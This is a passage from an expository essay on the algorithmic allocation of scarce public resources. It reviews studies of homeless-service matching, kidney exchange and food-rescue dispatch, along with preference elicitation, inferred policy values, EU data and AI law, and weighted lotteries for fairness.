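An agency can avoid all these problems with preferences by ignoring them and predicting what each allocation would do for people, but it then has to decide which outcomes count. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three principles that institutions use. They can help whoever is worst off now, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever will gain most. Suppose one place in a programme would raise the first applicant's welfare from 1 to 3, the second's from 4 to 8 and the third's from 7 to 9. The first applicant is worst off now, the third would be best off afterwards, and the second would gain most, so each principle selects a different person.

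Transplant systems often put the sickest patients first, elite schools may admit the children who will become most accomplished, and emergency doctors treat the patients whom treatment will help most. Putting the sickest first can save fewer lives, but Das notes that if society passes over the sickest, people may feel that it could abandon them too. Predictions of individual outcomes omit this reason for putting the sickest first.

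Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, applied predictions to homeless services in an American city. They used records of 10,043 households that entered the system between 2009 and 2012 and received one of four services:

- Homelessness prevention gives short-term help to households about to lose their homes.
- Emergency shelters provide a place to stay at once.
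- Rapid rehousing helps with the rent for up to two years.
- Transitional housing provides shared accommodation and a caseworker for up to two years.

A statistical model predicted each household's chance of asking for help again within two years under each service. A program then reassigned the households that arrived each week, using only the places that had been available that week, to minimise the number of households expected to ask again.

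The model predicted 2,855 returns under the actual allocation and 2,611 under the new one, or 8.5% fewer. About 35% of households had a lower risk under the new allocation, 44% stayed in the same service, and 21% had a higher risk. Those who benefited were more often homeless on arrival and had an average income of $872 a month, compared with $2,009 for those who did worse. But the households that did worse had more children, an average of 1.4 compared with 0.5. When Kube and colleagues ruled out any reassignment that would raise a household's risk by more than five percentage points, the expected number of returns rose only to 2,644, which kept 86% of the gain.

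These estimated gains may be too high. The same predictions were used to choose the allocation and to measure its success, which makes the selection effect likely. Caseworkers also saw things that the records don't contain. If they sent the most troubled families to shelters, the model may wrongly attribute some of those families' later difficulties to the shelters.

Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, designed a policy for Los Angeles, where over 75,000 people were homeless in 2024 and caseworkers partly rely on a survey that scores vulnerability from 0 to 17. The policy estimates each person's chance $m^t(x)$ of leaving homelessness with resource $t$, given their recorded characteristics $x$. It then subtracts a price $\mu^t$, which reflects how much good the resource could do for somebody else,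 and puts the person in the queue with the highest value of

$$m^t(x)-\mu^t.$$

Suppose rental help has a price of 5 percentage points and permanent supported housing has a price of 20. One person's chances are 50% with no housing, 60% with rental help and 78% with supported housing. After subtracting the prices, these become 50, 55 and 58, so this person joins the queue for supported housing. Another person's chances are 30%, 45% and 48%, which become 30, 40 and 28. This person joins the queue for rental help, even though they would be worse off than the first person if neither got housing.

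Tang and colleagues learned the policy from people assessed between 2015 and 2017 and tested it on those assessed in the next two years. They estimate that 54.3% of people would have left homelessness with no housing at all, 59.5% did so with housing as caseworkers allocated it, and 62.5% would have done so if the policy had allocated the same kind of housing. That would be about 500 more people a year than under the actual allocation. The 62.5% figure comes from a simulation, since nobody can observe how people would have fared with housing they didn't receive.

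The outcome measure is also crude. A person has "left homelessness" if they have no recorded contact with a shelter, a safe haven or street outreach in the next two years. Someone who moved to another county, or slept in a car without contacting any of these services, would count as a success. Kube and colleagues had a better measure because their city recorded every call to its homeless hotline. In their full data, 48% of the households that returned had asked for help but not received another place within two years.

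An agency that measures outcomes must still decide what is fair between groups. It could aim for equal shares of housing or for equal results, and these aims usually conflict. Tang and colleagues report that Black residents of Los Angeles received supported housing at about the same rate as others but returned to homelessness more often afterwards. The conflict was mild in this case, since adding a rule that gave minority groups at least as good a chance of housing as white residents lowered the overall success rate by only 0.02 points.

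*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) examines another conflict, which arises when groups respond differently to services. Suppose one group's success rate is 40% with the worst service and 80% with the best, while another's ranges from 60% to 70%. If the agency raises both groups 8 percentage points above their worst result, the first is still 32 points below its best and the second only 2. The agency must therefore decide whether people are entitled to complain about unequal gains or about unequal shortfalls.

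### What nobody asked the recipients

Das acknowledges setting preferences aside in most of the analysis, on the assumption that people would rather have some allocation than none. That is usually true, but people may still care strongly about which one they get. For 1,561 households in the study by Kube and colleagues, the model predicted the lowest risk of returning with transitional housing (39% on average), followed by rapid rehousing (43%) and a shelter (46%). A mother could reasonably accept four percentage points of extra risk to have a rented flat near her children's school instead of shared accommodation. An agency that minimises returns will not learn about such a preference, and one of the main ways the new allocation reduced returns was by moving households from rapid rehousing to transitional housing.

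People also know things that would improve the predictions. The records may not show that a former partner lives near the proposed flat, or that a sister nearby could look after the baby. The Los Angeles policy puts everyone with the same recorded characteristics in the same queue. This is consistent and protects people from favouritism, but it treats two people alike even if one would refuse the housing on offer.

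Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, showed this policy to 13 people who help set housing priorities in Los Angeles. The participants were open to such a tool if it worked alongside human decision-makers. One attraction is that clients or their caseworkers could see the client's place in a queue and estimated waiting time. The current system withholds some information from clients, partly to manage their expectations and partly to stop them from gaming it. Clients who don't know how matching works can't easily point out when the agency has misunderstood their situation.

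Kube and colleagues suggest letting workers override the model and recording their reasons, as a screening programme in New York has done. An agency could also let households choose when places are available. It could tell the mother that her estimated risk of needing help again is 39% with transitional housing and 43% with rental help, and explain what each involves. She might misjudge the risk or take a place that another family needs more, so the agency would still have to limit the options. But if many families chose rental help after seeing both figures, the agency would have good reason to think its outcome measure leaves out something they care about.

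## Who may infer preferences, and who chooses the fairness rule?

A mother who wants a flat near her children's school can correct an agency's guess about her preferences only if she knows the agency has made one. The agency may have based that guess on shelter records and hotline calls, information she did not give for that purpose.

### Consent and correction

A laboratory keeps a booking log so that two groups don't turn up for the same machine. If it fits preference models to the log, it uses the groups' data for a purpose they never agreed to. A notice and a chance to object may be enough for research groups. Consent means less in a housing office, because a family that needs a flat will probably sign whatever comes with the application. For this reason, the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats consent as doubtful when a public authority asks for it.

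People therefore need a way to refuse to have their preferences inferred without losing their fair share. If goods are divisible, the agency can give anyone who refuses $1/n$ of every good and divide the rest among the others by the Nash rule, which leaves none of them worse off than under an equal split. If Ana refused, she would get 5 instead of 6.67, losing only the gain from a better match. A housing agency could instead let people who refuse state their preferences on a form, or enter them in a lottery with the same odds as everyone else. These options also suit people with no records, whom the agency would otherwise treat as average.

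Few people could check a preference model directly. Ben doesn't know whether 6 and 4 are the right numbers for him, but he can say whether he would prefer a different share. An agency could show each person their proposed share and two or three close alternatives before making the allocation final. Some people will use the chance to exaggerate, but if the agency refuses all corrections for that reason, it will also fail to correct its mistakes about honest people.

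The agency also decides what preferences people can express. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (2025) considers a designer who has distributional aims and can restrict which comparisons participants reveal. Several allocations may meet those aims equally well, and a designer who imposes one without asking for any preference information can't tell which of them participants would like best. According to the paper, though, asking for more information doesn't necessarily benefit every participant.

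### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. For public housing, the legal basis is usually a law. Adding an official who approves whatever the model recommends may not avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily.

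The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Under its Annex III, these include systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Such systems will need human oversight, and authorities will have to tell people when one helps to decide their case. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

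A preference model that ranks applicants for housing would probably count as high-risk, but one that only predicts which flat an eligible family would like might fall outside the wording, even though it could determine where the family lives for ten years.

### Giving people the least they will accept

An agency that can predict which flat a family would like best can also predict the worst flat the family would accept. Waldinger estimates that half of the applicants in Cambridge would have accepted any development. A housing authority that could identify these applicants could send them to the buildings nobody else wants and save the better flats for people able to refuse.

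In divide-and-choose, a divider who knows the other person's values can take nearly all the gain. If Ana divides the two goods without knowing what Ben wants, she can be sure of only 5. If she knows his values, she can put just under five sixths of X in one pile and everything else in the other. Ben takes the second pile, which is worth barely more than 5 to him, and she keeps almost 6.67. If Ben divides and knows Ana's values, he can leave her with barely more than 5 and keep almost 6.25.

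Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, study how a divider could learn the other person's values. In each round, the divider splits a new, identical cake into two shares, and the chooser takes one. Each choice shows which share the chooser values more. If the divider makes a single cut, she can adjust its position from round to round until she finds the point where the chooser is indifferent. From then on, she can leave him the side she wants less, which he values at almost exactly half the cake.

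The cutter can keep more of the cake by making more cuts. In one of the paper's examples, she values every part of the cake equally, while the chooser likes some parts better than others. Two cuts are enough for her to keep five eighths of the cake. The chooser gets the other three eighths, which to him is worth exactly half of the whole cake's value.

Brânzei and Phillips prove that if the chooser always takes the share he prefers and the divider makes a fixed number of cuts, she can keep her regret from not knowing his values to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, her regret is only about ten times as large. Learning is much slower if she can divide the cake into arbitrarily complicated pieces, because his choices then reveal too little about his values.

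The chooser can slow her down by sometimes taking the worse share. If he is willing to give up a total that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, her best possible regret with two cuts grows roughly like $T^{5/6}$, so a hundred times as many rounds mean about 46 times as much regret. She does worse still if she doesn't know how much he will sacrifice. But a family can't turn down good flats just to keep a model from learning its preferences.

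Checking for envy won't reveal the exploitation, since a chooser who takes the share he prefers never envies the divider. The size of Ben's share won't reveal it either, because the Nash rule also leaves him with 5. But the Nash rule gives the same result whoever divides, while an exploitative divider's result depends on who holds the information. An agency that gains from what it withholds, for instance by filling unpopular buildings, should therefore commit to a rule before it sees anyone's estimated preferences. It could also publish how far each group's shares exceed the least that group would accept.

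### Rules learned from people's judgements

Officials usually choose the fairness rule. They know the service and are accountable for it, but their reasons are often unclear. For example, in a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors, and an algorithm finds the swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, note that the committees that set the algorithm's priorities often do so in an ad hoc and opaque way.

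They tried learning the priorities from the public. First they asked 100 people online which facts about patients should and shouldn't count. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had given it as an example. Habits that affect health and general health came next. A second group of 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of their comparisons, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6%.

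The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and used its scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that produced equally many transplants. In simulations of five years, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. When the scores were used, the most favoured type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those in which the patient had type O.

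The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order. This is reassuring, because the scores measure how predictably people favour one patient over another, not how much more a transplant for that patient matters. It also means that people in effect decided only the order. They ranked a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker below a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission, which patients with a history of addiction might well dispute. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights, and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and doctors.

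For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Over a year, the researchers built 23 preference models for staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. The models described each participant's view of who should get a donation, based on 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and other factors.

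Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, and ten of them thought the learned model represented them better. One man rejected his learned model because he thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case judgements, even though the model predicted 90% of his later choices and his own rule predicted only 76%. The answers also depended on how people were asked. A staff member paid most attention to travel time when comparing pairs, but favoured poor areas when writing a rule.

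For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank, and a dispatcher chooses from the twelve with the most points. Because the models contribute only rankings, nobody has to put different people's utilities on a common scale. The researchers ran the learned rule on 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
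| Donations to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The learned rule did better on every measure, so efficiency had not required the dispatchers' habits. But the comparison assumes that the dispatchers would have accepted the rule's first choice and that recipients would have taken the food.

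Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These reasons are understandable for a first trial, but the vote still excluded the people with the most at stake. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty. She could learn this only because the researchers showed participants one another's models.

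People may find it easier to agree on a rule than on who wants what. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) studied work schedules with 25 shift workers and three managers. The workers' preferences about their own shifts varied widely, but their models of how a manager should treat everyone were more alike.

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, doubt that collecting individual preferences is enough. They argue that a school system that tries to satisfy as many individual preferences as possible may hold back progress towards social justice. Choosing between two recipients, or two schools, also gives people no way to ask why there are so few good options. Robertson and Salehi want preferences to be one signal within a fuller democratic process.

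### Asking people how much inequality they accept

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose changing what the agency maximises. Besides asking people what they want, it asks how much they dislike being behind others ($\alpha_i$) and ahead of them ($\beta_i$). It then maximises the sum of

$$v_i = u_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_k \max(u_k-u_i,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_k \max(u_i-u_k,0).$$

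Under the sum rule, Ana gets X, Ben gets Y, and their utilities are 8 and 4. Moving part of X to Ben lowers their total utility by 2 for every 14 it takes off the gap between them. If Ana's dislike of being ahead and Ben's dislike of being behind add up to more than 1/7, the agency should therefore keep moving parts of X to Ben until it reaches the maximin allocation, where each has a utility of 5.71. Quite weak dislikes, such as 0.05 for Ana and 0.10 for Ben, are enough.

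Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in total utility grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality, and doesn't depend on how many people there are. Here the total falls by only 5%, but one person can lose far more. If ten people have almost identical tastes, the sum rule may give nearly everything to the one who values it very slightly more, and a slight aversion to inequality can cut that person's utility to about a tenth of what it was. Shirali and colleagues reply that the original allocation may be at fault, and their reply seems right in this case.

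The proposal has two weaknesses for an agency that infers preferences. It requires everyone's utilities to be on a common scale, which the agency can't infer from people's choices. It also gives people at the bottom a reason to overstate how much inequality bothers them. Even if Ana doesn't mind being ahead, Ben can raise his utility from 4 to 5.71 by claiming an $\alpha$ of 0.15. An agency could avoid this by asking people about inequality before they know where they will end up, or by asking about divisions in which they have no share.

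### Reading the values in an existing policy

An agency acts on values even if it has never stated them. For example, if a place would raise one family's welfare by 3 units and another's by 2, and the agency gives both families equal priority, it is acting as though each unit of welfare mattered 1.5 times as much for the second family.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this idea into a method. They first estimate how much a programme would benefit each household, ideally from a randomised trial. They then assume that the programme ranks household $i$ by

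$$w(x_i)\Bigl(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\Bigr)$$

plus random error. Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's gain in outcome $j$, such as health, $b_j$ is the value of that outcome, and $a$ is the value of taking part whatever the results. The weight $w$ depends on the household's characteristics $x_i$. A logit model, like those that infer people's preferences from their choices, finds the weights and values that best explain the ranking.

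*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, a 2022 draft, infers the values implied by PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, from how the programme ranked households. Indigenous households were more likely to get a place, but they also benefited more, and the ranking favoured them less than their larger gains would have justified if everyone's welfare counted equally. The draft estimates that their implied weight was 11.7% lower than other households'. The study's 2025 version says only that it was no higher and, if anything, lower. The policy did give extra weight to poorer, larger and less educated households, much as Mexican residents did in a survey. The weights it implied for consumption, health and schooling also differed from the households' own.

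The method lets people argue about an agency's aims as well as its rules. For example, the researchers calculate that a programme aimed only at schooling should have given priority to richer households, which few people would have guessed or wanted. But the method can't show what officials intended. If they misjudged who would benefit, it may record their mistake as a value, just as a preference model may record Ben's mistakes as tastes. The results also depend on which outcomes and characteristics the analyst includes. If officials favour one ethnic group and the analyst leaves ethnicity out, the bias may appear as a concern for people on a certain income.

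### Should chance decide part of the allocation?

Any of these rules can rank one applicant only narrowly above another. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that the agency should then often hold a lottery. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who thinks that people can have a *claim* to a good, based for example on need or desert, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a chance of getting it is the next best thing. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first ignores a claim that is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims would give them chances of 51% and 49%.

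A lottery gives up a known benefit, though a small one in this case, because the average chance of survival falls from 51% to 50.02%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if someone with a weak claim beat someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with survival chances of 99% and 1%. The expected loss there is also just under one percentage point, since the second patient would rarely win, so Hooker's point must be about fairness to the first patient. The expected loss is much larger between these two cases. With chances of 75% and 25%, a weighted lottery would lose an average of one life in every eight such decisions.

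Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, the 125 with the strongest claims get one, and the next 250 people enter a weighted draw for the other 125. They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, using a model to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year. Among the quarter with the highest predictions, 63.3% did. The partial lottery lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop was smaller when they retrained the model on different halves of the data and held the draw among people those models disagreed about. With one type of model, they drew lots for 32% of the places and the figure fell by 0.2 points.

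They also reply that the benefit a lottery gives up may not be real, because the predictions are uncertain. This is only partly convincing. If one applicant has a 60% chance of benefiting and another has a 50% chance, choosing the first does more good on average, however uncertain each outcome is. Uncertainty favours a lottery when the agency can't tell which of two people has the stronger claim, and in that case the lottery gives up almost no benefit. A better argument for lotteries applies when several agencies use the same model. Without lotteries, the same people may be turned down by every agency, while independent draws make it less likely that anyone is shut out completely.

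Lotteries are less helpful to people the data describe poorly. Jain and colleagues identified the 20% of people least similar to those in the records, and drew lots among them for the places the model would have given that group, which were only 1–3% of all places. The lottery spread these places more evenly within the group, but it couldn't give the group more places if the model had underestimated the whole group. An agency that suspects this would have to set aside more places for the group before drawing lots.
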